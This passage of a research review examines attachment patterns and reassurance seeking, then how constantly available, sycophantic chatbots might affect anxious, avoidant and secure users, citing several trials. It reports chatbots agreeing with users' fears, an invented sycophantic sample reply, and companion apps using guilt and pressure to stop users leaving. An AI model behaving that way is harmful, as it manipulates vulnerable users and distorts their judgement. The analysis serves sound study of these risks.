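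The trust result has a flaw. One of the two diary questions about reassurance seeking asked whether the partner had become irritated by it, so a high score could reflect a bad evening as much as frequent reassurance seeking, and a bad evening might lower trust by itself.

The psychologist James Coyne proposed in 1976 that repeated requests wear out the partner. Coyne was writing about depression, and Thomas Joiner and colleagues later developed the account and tested it. It runs in a loop, which Cannon sets out in detail:

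1. Someone who feels low or worthless asks a partner whether they are loved.
2. The partner says yes, and means it.
3. The person suspects that the answer came from pity or obligation, and asks again.
4. The partner grows frustrated and starts to withdraw.
5. The withdrawal makes the person feel worse, which gives them more reason to ask.

Coyne thought that the person doesn't believe the answer because partners keep saying the right things while their tone and manner show annoyance, which the person notices. A partner might say "of course I love you" for the fourth time without looking up from their phone. Joiner and colleagues added that people with a low opinion of themselves may enjoy praise but still find it false, and that they also want others to see them accurately. Swann and Bosson suggest that the repeated question wears on the partner because it implies that the person didn't believe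 the last answer.

The evidence that reassurance seeking leads to rejection is fairly weak. *Excessive reassurance seeking, depression, and interpersonal rejection* (2008), a meta-analysis by Starr and Davila, combined 38 studies of 6,973 people and found a correlation of .32 between reassurance seeking and current depression. Cannon reports that the correlation with rejection was only .14, or .17 among romantic couples. Reassurance seeking accounts for about 2 or 3% of the variation in rejection.

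The causation could also be reversed, since people may ask for reassurance because they can tell that their partner is losing interest. A study that followed 118 women and their partners for a year has the same problem. Women who sought more reassurance at the start were left by their partners sooner, although reassurance seeking did not predict break-ups in general. The link appeared only for break-ups that the partner initiated, which fits Coyne's account, but some of these women may have sought reassurance because they expected their partner to leave.

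Cannon tried to determine the direction of causation with an experiment. The couples sat in separate rooms, and each person received a sheet of questions supposedly chosen by their partner. In one condition, the questions sought reassurance, such as whether the person still felt as strongly as at the start of the relationship. In another, the questions were trivial. A third group answered the reassurance questions for the experimenter, to check whether thinking about such things was unpleasant in itself.

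People who believed that their partner had asked for reassurance felt more frustrated and less close, but only if the partner scored high on depression. If the partner scored low, they felt closer than people in the other two conditions. So asking for reassurance isn't off-putting in itself. But one sheet of questions is hardly excessive, and some of the questions invited criticism as well as praise. A depressed partner might also have asked similar questions many times before the experiment.

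Edward Lemay, who supervised Cannon's thesis, has studied a process that can occur even if the partner never tires. *Does expressing relationship insecurities perpetuate them?* summarizes work in which Lemay and Margaret Clark argue that people who have shown their insecurity come to believe their partner sees them as fragile. They then assume the partner is choosing words carefully to spare their feelings. You can't judge your speech by a friend's praise if you think the friend would have praised it even if it was bad.

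Across several studies, people who said they had expressed vulnerabilities doubted their partner's sincerity more, because they believed the partner saw them as vulnerable. These doubts predicted feeling rejected, which in turn predicted belittling the partner and expressing more vulnerability. In an experiment, Lemay and Clark also led people to believe that a new acquaintance saw them as vulnerable. These people became more doubtful that the acquaintance's expressed feelings were genuine. Partner fatigue cannot explain that result, because a new acquaintance has had no time to become exhausted.

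Coyne's and Lemay's accounts differ on whether a patient, affectionate partner would solve the problem. In Coyne's account, a partner who never got annoyed would break the loop at the fourth step. In Lemay's, patience might make things worse, because an anxious person could take unfailing kindness as a sign that the partner is being careful.

For attachment anxiety, the couple studies fit Lemay's account better. Evraire and colleagues predicted that anxious people's reassurance seeking would lower their partners' trust the next day, but it didn't. In the 2005 studies, partners noticed each other's reassurance seeking, but relationship quality depended mainly on avoidance. The harm seemed to be mostly in the anxious person's own mind. However, these couples were young or content, and the diaries covered only two weeks, so the studies can't rule out that partners lose patience over several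 months.

In the diary study by Evraire and colleagues, however, avoidant men trusted their partners less on days after they had sought more reassurance, while their partners trusted them more. Perhaps the partners took a request from someone who seldom makes one as a sign that he cared. Anxious women also trusted their partners more after the partner had asked them for reassurance, which may be because feeling needed convinced them more than being told they were loved. Evraire and colleagues had not predicted either result, and each appeared in only one sex, so both need replication.

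Reassurance sometimes works. *Mind the Gap* reports that people who saw their partner as responsive to their needs tended to feel more secure in that relationship, even after accounting for how secure they were in general. Feeling secure might itself make people see their partner as responsive. But the result is consistent with the idea that people benefit more from believing the care is real than from getting more reassuring answers.

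### Where the fearful pattern drops out

Few of these studies compare all four patterns. *Attachment styles among young adults* does, but it measured people's usual difficulties with others and did not observe anyone seeking comfort. Most of the evidence on what people do under stress comes from studies that gave each person two attachment scores or sorted people into three groups.

| Evidence | Basis of comparison | Can it identify fearful people? |
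|---|---|---|
| *Attachment styles among young adults*, interpersonal problems | all four patterns | yes |
| Simpson, Rholes and Nelligan, waiting couples | degree of security | no |
| Fraley and Shaver, airport couples | anxiety and avoidance | only by combining two separate effects |
| Collins, explanations of a partner's behaviour | three groups | no, it probably mixes them with preoccupied people |
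| Shaver, Schachner and Mikulincer, diaries | anxiety and avoidance | only by combining two separate effects |
| Evraire and colleagues, diaries | anxiety and avoidance | only by combining two separate effects |
| Lemay and Clark, doubts about sincerity | expressed vulnerability | no |

One experiment did find a difference between fearful and dismissing people. According to the University of Illinois overview, Fraley and Shaver measured skin conductance while adults talked about losing their partner. Dismissing people were as aroused as everyone else, but when told to suppress their thoughts and feelings, they were able to reduce their arousal and pay less attention to the loss. Fearful people were less successful. Deactivation therefore seems to work for dismissing people, at least briefly in a laboratory, while fearful people may keep quiet but stay upset.

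It is still unclear whether fearful people eventually ask someone for help. The diary data give an estimate of +0.06, which puts them close to average, but the model did not include an interaction between anxiety and avoidance, so it could not capture any effect specific to people who are high in both.

Averages would also hide the alternation the theory allows for. Someone who scores 5 for reassurance seeking one day and 1 the next averages 3, the same as someone who scores 3 every day. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare how much each person's score varies from day to day, which they could do with two weeks of daily diaries.

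## How agreeable, always-available replies could affect each pattern

Chatbots answer at any hour and many tend to agree with the user, whereas a partner may be asleep, busy or fed up, and may disagree. Constant availability and sycophancy usually come together, but they are separate properties. A friend can be flattering but take two days to reply, and a chatbot can reply at three in the morning that neither it nor the user can tell from the information given.

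### Cheaper answers and more agreeable ones

A chatbot's constant availability makes asking easier. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, argue that an answer is most likely to cut short useful doubt if it comes quickly, sounds certain, fits the exact fear, takes little effort to get and is available without limit. Relatives tire of a repeated question and friends push back, but a chatbot can answer it twenty times. On this theory, a person who answered instantly and without limit would have the same effect.

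Sycophancy affects the content of the answer. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), a first-person study of using ChatGPT during panic attacks, describes it as an assistant matching the user's stated view or revising a correct answer after the user objects.

Agreement isn't always comforting, however. An agreeable chatbot could say yes to both "He still loves me, doesn't he?" and "He's obviously going off me", so a worried user could get opposite answers on the same evening by wording the question differently. Sycophancy also varies between products and versions, as Zaboski and colleagues point out, so predictions about it apply only to chatbots that have it.

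### Preoccupied users and the reinforcement loop

A chatbot could turn a preoccupied person's bids for care into a habit in five steps:

1. Worry: a partner hasn't replied, and the user takes the silence as a loss of interest.
2. Request: the user asks the chatbot about it, with no risk of annoying anyone.
3. Relief: an answer arrives within seconds and the distress drops.
4. Habit: the relief rewards the asking, so the user asks sooner next time. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, because the reward is the removal of something unpleasant.
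5. Lost practice: the user never finds out that waiting is bearable, so the next silence feels at least as bad.

Anish, Cherian and colleagues (2026), in *The comfort paradox in emotional AI*, describe much the same loop. Zaboski and colleagues explain the last step through exposure therapy, in which people lose a fear by predicting a disaster and seeing that it doesn't happen. Reassurance settles the question before the person can find out whether the prediction was right. Both papers are theoretical, and Zaboski and colleagues say that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens this kind of learning.

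Constant availability alone could keep a user coming back for reassurance, even if every answer were honest. Sycophancy would make this worse, because a sycophantic chatbot can give the comforting answer the user wants or confirm the user's fear, which creates a new reason to ask.

Human partners eventually get irritated by repeated requests for reassurance, which limits the asking. In Coyne's account of reassurance seeking, that irritation also causes the harm, so a chatbot that never gets irritated should help. In the reinforcement account, however, such a chatbot removes the only limit on asking. Lemay's work suggests that anxious people might also doubt the chatbot's kindness, just as they doubt a partner's.

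A clinical case shows something like both repeated reassurance-seeking and doubt about the reassurance. Armstrong (2026), in *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, describes "Hailey", a woman in her mid-twenties who uploaded screenshots of her texts with a new partner and asked ChatGPT whether he was losing interest. She knew chatbots flatter people and told it not to sugarcoat its answers, then asked, "Are you just saying that?" She kept using it even when it made her feel worse. She also lost confidence in her own judgement, although she kept up her friendships.

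Hailey may not have a preoccupied attachment pattern. Armstrong did not measure attachment. Hailey had generalized anxiety disorder, and she asked about emails, job applications and admissions as well as men. A general difficulty with uncertainty would explain all of these questions, while attachment anxiety would explain only some. Her suspicion may also be unusual, since *Technological folie à deux* reports that users typically underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are.

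Anish and colleagues expect the loop to weaken if people use the chatbot only occasionally, or if it delays its answers, prompts reflection or limits the period of support. They also compare reassurance from AI to the unpredictable rewards of a slot machine. The comparison seems wrong for a chatbot that soothes the user every time. In learning experiments, habits that were rewarded every time usually fade faster once the rewards stop than habits that were rewarded only sometimes. A preoccupied user might therefore find it easier to give up a reliable chatbot than an unreliable partner.

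### Dismissing users: no interest, or closeness at no cost?

Dismissing people suppress their need for others, and two opposite predictions follow from this.

People high in avoidance may have no interest in a chatbot's company. The review *Conversational AI and Personal Growth* links avoidant attachment to withdrawal from conversational AI. *Human-AI attachment* (Shu, Lai and He, 2026) cites a case study of people living with a social robot. Those high in avoidance could be satisfied with how the robot worked, but they kept further away and spent less time with it.

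Avoidant people may want closeness and avoid only the dependence on another person that usually comes with it. A user owes a chatbot no favours and can close it mid-sentence without explaining why. Arriaga, Kumashiro and colleagues (2017), in *Revising working models across time*, cite experiments by Carvallo and Gabriel in which avoidant people reacted more positively when they learned that others accepted them than when they received no such information. This suggests that they still want acceptance. Saracini, Cornejo-Plaza and Cippitani (2025), in *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships*, also expect both anxious and avoidant people to be more prone than secure people to bond with chatbots.

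Yang and Oshio found that avoidance towards people was uncorrelated with avoidance towards AI, which is evidence against the idea that people who keep their distance from others simply do the same with AI. But the correlation could also be zero because some dismissing users ignore chatbots while others warm to them.

Some companions ask their users for reassurance, and these offer a better test of what dismissing users want. One participant in the interview study *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) had a companion that constantly asked her to confirm that she loved him. If dismissing users want closeness without dependence, they should take to an undemanding companion and abandon one like this. If they have no interest in closeness, they should use neither much.

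A chatbot's constant availability should matter less to dismissing users than the freedom to leave. Sycophancy could still harm them, because the chatbot may enthusiastically agree with a user who says "I'm better off on my own." Such users would then likely have fewer chances to discover that other people can be helpful. This loss need not cause distress, so a scale of emotional dependence would probably miss it.

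### Fearful users: the wish without the fear

A chatbot that cannot reject anyone might remove a fearful person's fear of rejection but leave the wish for closeness intact. It might then become that person's only source of comfort, whereas for preoccupied people, who already ask partners and friends for comfort, it would be one more source.

Shu and colleagues give the example of a socially anxious user who uses a chatbot to practise self-expression without fear of rejection. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* adds that such users can control the pace of the conversation. Social anxiety and the fearful pattern both involve a fear of being judged badly, but they aren't the same, since someone can dread parties and still trust their partner completely.

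For someone who hears disagreement as rejection, a chatbot's sycophancy may matter as much as its availability. A chatbot that is always there but sometimes disagrees could still feel risky. One that agrees with everything removes that risk, but the user then learns nothing about how to get through a disagreement.

The rival prediction is that fearful people would distrust the chatbot too, because they think poorly of others as well as themselves. They may worry about who reads their messages or expect the company to take the chatbot away. They would then hold back from it as they do from people, or confide in it one day and delete the app the next.

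The two predictions differ in the product term (anxiety × avoidance):

reliance = constant + b₁ × anxiety + b₂ × avoidance + b₃ × (anxiety × avoidance)

If a typical member of each pattern is one unit above or below average on each score, fearful users' reliance exceeds preoccupied users' by 2(b₂ + b₃). If b₁ is 0.30, b₂ is −0.10 and b₃ is 0.20, avoidance lowers reliance on average, but fearful users still score 0.20 higher on reliance than preoccupied users. With four groups of equal size, leaving out the product term would give the same b₁ and b₂ but wrongly rank preoccupied users highest.

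### Secure users: a supplement with limits

For secure people, a chatbot that is available at three in the morning is a convenience, and they can tell a friend about the problem the next day. *Conversational AI and Personal Growth* accordingly associates secure attachment with limited, supplementary use.

Secure people won't necessarily use chatbots less. Shu and colleagues cite studies in which secure people trusted AI more and spent longer with robots. Their chatbot use should differ in that it doesn't displace time with other people or become hard to stop.

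However, secure attachment does not obviously protect people against bad advice. People who expect goodwill from others may be less likely to question whether a chatbot is just telling them what they want to hear. A secure person who describes a family quarrel to a sycophantic chatbot could end up as convinced that they were right as anyone else would. Using a chatbot as a supplement also depends on having other relationships, which a person can lose through bereavement or a move abroad without any change in their attachment pattern.

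### The case for steady responsiveness

The opposite hypothesis, that a chatbot could reduce clinging, has a good basis in attachment theory. If people learn to cling from inconsistent care, a chatbot might help them learn that they don't need to, because few partners could be as consistent.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists consistent availability, validation and empathic responses as features that can support secure attachment. He warns that abrupt updates and erratic responses in a crisis may undermine it, and argues that regulators and designers should aim to prevent dysfunctional attachment rather than attachment itself.

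A chatbot that built security would serve as what attachment researchers call a secure base, a source of confidence that helps someone go out and do things. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness companion felt more connected to their university than students given nothing. But he considers the evidence that chatbots can serve as a secure base the most tentative part of his case, because such studies rarely compare the chatbot with other kinds of support.

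### Calming someone and changing what they expect

The Attachment Security Enhancement Model, which Arriaga and colleagues set out in *Revising working models across time*, helps explain when responsiveness might build security. It distinguishes what calms an insecure person now from what makes them less insecure over the years.

Partners can calm anxious people in the moment with "safe" strategies, such as expressing commitment and soothing strong emotions. "Soft" strategies, such as letting the person withdraw and keeping requests matter-of-fact, suit avoidant people better. Chatbots can do most of this. They also avoid a problem described in the model, in which partners grow weary and their reassurance starts to sound hollow.

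The model's other objection still applies to a chatbot. Anxious people who receive reassurance learn that someone is there for them, but still doubt that they are capable or worthwhile on their own. Arriaga and colleagues suggest that reassurance alone might "feed" insecurity. They think attachment anxiety declines when people gain confidence in their own abilities, especially outside the relationship, and avoidance declines when depending on someone turns out well.

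Arriaga, Eller and colleagues (2020) tested the part about anxiety in *Self-Efficacy and Declines Over Time in Attachment Anxiety*, which followed 137 couples who were having their first child. Both partners filled in questionnaires before the birth and every six months afterwards for two years. When people felt more reassured by their partner than usual, their attachment anxiety was also lower. A two-point rise on the 2-to-14 reassurance scale, about one standard deviation, went with anxiety 0.12 points lower on a seven-point scale. But reassurance predicted no change in anxiety six months later (a coefficient of 0.00). Each extra point of confidence as a parent, on a five-point scale, predicted anxiety 0.09 points lower six months later.

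This supports the model only modestly. The effect of confidence is small (confidence interval −0.16 to −0.01). Partners' reports of how much reassurance they gave did not predict the other person's anxiety, so feeling reassured may partly be a result of being less anxious. The zero effect is also some evidence against the view that reassurance makes people worse, because anxiety didn't rise afterwards. A chatbot could still have a different effect, because it offers unlimited answers, unlike a partner with a newborn.

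*Filling the Void*, an earlier study of 134 committed couples by Arriaga, Kumashiro and colleagues, gives the model more support. Over a year, attachment anxiety fell among people who felt that their partner valued their personal goals, and avoidance fell among people who trusted their partner. Neither factor made a separate difference to the other outcome.

According to the model, anxious people gain most when they can credit a success to their own efforts. Sycophantic chatbots will praise almost any goal, so users learn little about themselves from that praise. To do more than soothe a preoccupied user, a chatbot would have to do something like help her prepare for a difficult meeting and afterwards ask what she did that made it go well. If this worked, she should come to need the chatbot less.

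Making someone less avoidant would be harder for a chatbot. In a study of new parents that Arriaga and colleagues cite, avoidant husbands became less avoidant if they gave their wives more support. A chatbot has no real need for support, and a dismissing user may learn from its reliability only that chatbots are reliable. To change what the user expects of people, the chatbot would have to encourage the user to turn to other people, and those people would have to respond well.

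### One message, two replies

The following example is an invented illustration. At nine in the evening someone types: "He hasn't replied, he must be leaving me."

A sycophantic reply might be: "I'm so sorry. You know him best, and if it feels like he's pulling away, he probably is. You deserve better. I'm always here for you."

A warm reply that questions the inference might be: "Waiting like this is horrible. But so far you only know that he hasn't answered. What was the reason last time he went quiet? If there's still nothing tomorrow, you could ring him. What would you like to do this evening?"

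The warm reply resembles one of the two styles compared in *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation*. In that style, the chatbot names the emotion, invites another interpretation and helps the user choose one feasible step.

A preoccupied user should find the sycophantic reply both alarming and comforting, because it confirms her fear and offers the chatbot as the remedy. She will probably write again within minutes, perhaps asking whether there is any hope. The warm reply should bring less immediate relief, and she may rephrase the question to get a firmer answer. If she waits and he replies at eleven, she will see that her prediction was wrong. But even a sensible reply could become a ritual if she asks for it ten times a night.

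A dismissing user would seldom send this message. If he did, the sycophantic reply would give him grounds to withdraw first, and he might end the relationship without calling his partner. He would seem calm and might not write again, so someone counting his messages would see no sign of a problem. The warm reply's opening sympathy might put him off, but its practical suggestion could work. Arriaga and colleagues cite a study of married couples in which avoidant people responded with less anger to direct, practical messages than to emotional ones.

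### What would count against each prediction

Zaboski and colleagues pair each of their predictions about obsessive–compulsive disorder with a result that would refute it. The table does the same for predictions about the four attachment patterns, including the rival predictions. The refuting results apply if researchers measure attachment before chatbot use begins.

| Pattern | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
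|---|---|---|
| Preoccupied (reinforcement loop) | Unlimited instant answers make users ask again sooner and tolerate uncertainty less. | Users randomly assigned to delayed or limited answers ask again just as soon and tolerate uncertainty no better. |
| Preoccupied (steady responsiveness) | Months of reliable replies lower attachment anxiety towards people and reduce the need to ask. | Anxiety falls no more than in a group that gets comparable support without AI, or users ask more and more. |
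| Dismissing (no interest) | Users stay distant from any companion, however undemanding. | They grow as close to an undemanding companion as secure users do. |
| Dismissing (closeness without dependence) | Users bond with an undemanding companion and leave a needy one. | They don't bond with the undemanding one, or the companion's demands put them off no more than anyone else. |
| Fearful (fear removed) | Users confide in the chatbot what they hide from people, and rely on it more than their two separate scores predict. | They confide no more in the chatbot than in people, or the product term is zero or negative. |
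| Fearful (distrust carries over) | Users hold back from the chatbot as they do from people, or alternate between confiding and withdrawing. | They confide steadily, and as much as preoccupied users do. |
| Secure | Even frequent use leaves human contact intact, but sycophantic advice still misleads. | Human contact falls as much as it does among insecure users, or sycophantic advice sways secure users clearly less. |

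## Experiments that vary how the chatbot behaves

Experiments, unlike surveys, can separate a chatbot's effects on people from their reasons for using it. If researchers assign people to chatbots at random, the groups start out alike on average, so any later difference beyond chance comes from the chatbot.

But nobody can assign attachment patterns at random. To test whether preoccupied users are at particular risk from a sycophantic chatbot, researchers have to measure attachment beforehand and see whether the chatbot affects some people more than others:

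outcome = constant + b₁ × sycophantic + b₂ × anxiety + b₃ × (sycophantic × anxiety)

"Sycophantic" is 1 for people given the sycophantic chatbot and 0 for people given an ordinary one. The coefficient b₂ measures how anxious people fare with the ordinary chatbot, and they might well be lonelier than others whichever chatbot they use. Only b₃ measures whether sycophancy affects anxious people more than others. To compare all four patterns, researchers would also need to include avoidance and its products with the other terms.

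### Attachment in a trial of ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues' four-week trial of ChatGPT, run by the MIT Media Lab with OpenAI, included an attachment questionnaire. The researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating with three kinds of topic. Participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice, or spoke to a more expressive one. They talked about anything they liked, about impersonal subjects, or about personal ones such as what they were grateful for. They exchanged more than 300,000 messages, an average of over 300 each.

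The attachment questionnaire was a nine-item form of the Adult Attachment Scale, which measures comfort with closeness, willingness to depend on others and anxiety about relationships. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, people with higher scores were lonelier at the end of the experiment (coefficient 0.11). Their scores did not significantly predict emotional dependence on the chatbot (0.04) or problematic use (0.03).

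This is weak evidence that attachment doesn't matter, because Fang and colleagues combined the three parts of the scale into one score. Suppose the parts count equally and each runs from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more insecurity. A strongly preoccupied person might score 5 for anxiety, 2 for discomfort with closeness and 2 for discomfort with depending on others. A strongly dismissing person might score 1, 4 and 4. Both average 3, so if preoccupied people became more dependent on the chatbot and dismissing people less so, the combined score could miss both effects. If higher scores on the closeness and dependence items meant more comfort instead, secure and fearful people would get similar combined scores.

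The first version also linked "emotional avoidance" to loneliness (0.07). The emotional avoidance score comes from a different questionnaire, the Emotional Vulnerability Scale, and doesn't measure attachment avoidance, so this result isn't a finding about people with a dismissing attachment style.

These coefficients correspond to b₂ in the equation above, not b₃. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so insecure people might have ended up just as lonely without it, and a better measure of attachment would not have resolved this.

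Fang and colleagues revised the paper in October 2025, and the new abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. This weakens the earlier finding that personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent. That finding came from a comparison that held time with the chatbot constant, which can mislead if the topic affects how long people stay. If most people soon tire of discussing their feelings, those who continue for twenty minutes may be unusually lonely. Comparing them with people who spent twenty minutes on a topic of their choice would then make personal topics look harmful.

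According to the revised abstract, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The trial didn't assign them to heavy use, so this correlation has the same weakness as one from a survey. The abstract also links trust in the chatbot and social attraction to it with dependence and problematic use, but it doesn't mention attachment, so the loneliness result from the first version shouldn't be given much weight.

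Older experiments changed how secure people felt instead of how a chatbot behaved. In *Attachment and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Omri Gillath and colleagues (2021) first found that people with higher attachment anxiety trusted AI less. They then used priming, exposing people to cues that bring a feeling to mind. Cues that heightened attachment anxiety lowered trust in AI, and cues of security raised it. In a further study, security cues increased trust compared with neutral ones, while merely pleasant cues did not.

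Preoccupied people may still take readily to chatbots despite these results, because people can rely on something they don't trust. Hailey, the woman in Armstrong's case report, suspected ChatGPT of flattering her but kept consulting it. The experiments also predate ChatGPT, and trusting AI in general is quite different from wanting comfort from a particular chatbot.

### Turning up the chatbot's warmth

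Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested chatbot behaviour more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varying how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. At the strong end, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, disclosed things about itself and expressed interest in the user. At the other end, it was cold and formal.

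To do this, they altered the model's internal workings. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Kirk and colleagues used thousands of paired examples to find a direction in those numbers that makes relationship-seeking replies more likely. Adding this "steering vector" to the activations makes the chatbot warmer, and subtracting it makes the chatbot colder. A multiplier, λ, sets the dose:

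new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The trial used five doses of steering, from −1 to +1, with 0 leaving the model (Llama-3.1-70B) unchanged. The researchers steered the model instead of giving it written instructions about how warm to be, because participants might have persuaded it to ignore instructions. They ran a simulation in which a user asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through. The behaviour of models that followed written instructions shifted by around four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model's shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

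The main trial recruited 2,028 British adults, who talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional topics or government policy, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again a month later.

The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones. All outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100.

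| Outcome | Warmer minus colder |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Finding it engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Liking it | +5.4 |
| Reliance (wanting to consult it between sessions, acting on its advice) | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |

People's enjoyment and their wish to continue changed in different ways. In the first session, participants found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Feeling understood also declined over the month. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster with warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", as it does in some addictions.

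That interpretation needs some caution because most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot altogether, and because only one item measured sadness, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". People may be a little sad at the end of anything they have done every day for a month. However, this wouldn't explain why participants with warmer versions were sadder, since everyone's trial ended, or why they became more interested in AI companionship, an effect that did not appear among people who had only one session.

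Kirk and colleagues call several of these outcomes "attachment", but they mean attachment to the AI. The pre-trial questionnaires they describe cover depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact, well-being, and past and intended use of AI companionship, but not attachment to other people.

Kirk and colleagues identified a group whose attachment patterns would be worth knowing. They sorted participants by the direction in which their liking and wanting of the chatbot changed over the month. Twenty-three per cent came to want it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency forming. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more person showed this pattern. For every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warmer version instead of policy with a colder one, about one more did.

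"Dependency" is a strong word for some of these people. Someone whose sadness rose from 20 to 24 while their liking fell from 70 to 68 would apparently qualify, even though they would hardly miss the chatbot. Still, if preoccupied people were much more common in this group than among the other participants, that would be a reason to look at them more closely.

At the end of the trial, the researchers also observed behavior directly by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Those who did had reported much more sadness than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9). The goodbye rate did not differ significantly between warmer and colder versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Perhaps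 a cold reply to a goodbye feels like a small rejection. If so, it should bother preoccupied and fearful people most.

Engagement and attachment to the AI peaked at a warmth dose of +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model matched a dose of about +0.28, fairly close to the peak. Dismissing users might prefer a cooler chatbot and preoccupied users a warmer one, but a single average curve would not show this.

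### What the warmth trial leaves untested

The steering vector that made the chatbot warmer also made it more sycophantic. As Kirk and colleagues increased the dose from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than in the trial, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. Participants with warmer chatbots therefore probably also had more agreeable ones, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. A preoccupied user might be safe with a warm chatbot that disagrees when it should.

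The trial limited everyone to one short session a day, so nobody could ask the same question ten times in an evening. It therefore couldn't test the reinforcement loop, which depends on unlimited access. The closest measure is the wish to consult the chatbot between sessions, but this doesn't show what participants would do if they could.

The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner did. People who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed policy, and the gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Fang and colleagues, by contrast, report no significant effect of assigned topics in their revised abstract, but the two studies measured different outcomes. Reliance in the British trial included acting on the chatbot's advice, and discussions of government policy produce little advice that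 anyone can act on, so part of the gap may reflect the subject matter rather than a growing need for the chatbot.

### Loneliness and well-being

Reliance is harmful only if it leaves the user worse off, and the British trial found little sign that warmer chatbots did this. Kirk and colleagues combined their questionnaires into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Warmer chatbots changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). They improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than colder versions did, but this benefit shrank over the month.

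Participants who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health at the end than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who had only one session, but those who discussed policy were better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations might have kept people from a benefit they could have had elsewhere, without harming them directly. The comparison with people who had one session is less secure than the others, however, because participants were not randomly assigned to one session or a month of them.

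How well chatbots appear to relieve loneliness depends partly on what researchers compare them with. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence journal entry every day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

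A journal doesn't reply, so if kind and prompt replies reduce loneliness by themselves, the students with the chatbot should have done better than those who wrote a sentence in a journal. The advantage of texting a person is harder to interpret, because new students need friends and a stranger at the same university might become one. The trial gives little support to the hope that steady responsiveness will make people more secure, although two weeks is a short time and loneliness is not the same as attachment anxiety.

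*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a larger experiment in which CESifo, a research network based in Munich, followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. The experiment found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier even if they feel good about the conversation. With two equal groups, a sample that large would give researchers a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, which few people would notice in themselves.

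So the average effects on loneliness seem to be small, whether chatbots increase it or reduce it. We would expect a small average if chatbots barely affect anyone, but also if they harm a minority, such as preoccupied users, and leave most people unaffected.

### Replies that take the user's side

Sycophancy has clearer effects on judgement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues report two experiments on how people respond to advice about conflicts, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic reply. In the other, they chatted with a model about a real conflict from their lives.

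Participants who received sycophantic replies were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. They also trusted the model more, rated its replies as better and said they were more likely to use it again. One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can do harm without any long-term reliance, as in the invented case of the man who stops speaking to his sister. It is weaker evidence about dependence, despite the paper's title, because people can trust a chatbot and intend to come back to it without depending on it emotionally.

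Cheng and colleagues write that "anyone" can be susceptible to sycophantic AI. Their results fit the prediction that secure people are no better protected against flattering advice than others. But the same average effect could also arise if half the participants had changed their minds a great deal and the other half not at all. To test whether susceptibility varies with attachment, researchers would have to compare the effect at different levels of anxiety and avoidance.

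A drop in willingness to make peace might also mean different things depending on the user's attachment pattern. A dismissing person who loses interest in repairing a quarrel may lose the relationship. A preoccupied person may already have apologized five times, and being a little less eager to apologize again could help both people. Researchers who compare the patterns would therefore need to ask what people did about the conflict and how it turned out, as well as how willing they were to make peace.

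### Appeals to stay

Some companion apps try to keep the user talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2025 paper by De Freitas and colleagues, examines what happens when a user says goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues had a GPT model play the part of a user on six apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a farewell. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two coders sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

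- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon;
- hinting at something the user will miss;
- implying that the companion will suffer if the user goes;
- pressing the user with questions;
- carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye;
- describing the companion physically holding the user back.

Five of the six apps used such tactics, in more than a third of farewells on average. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none, so companion chatbots can be designed without these appeals.

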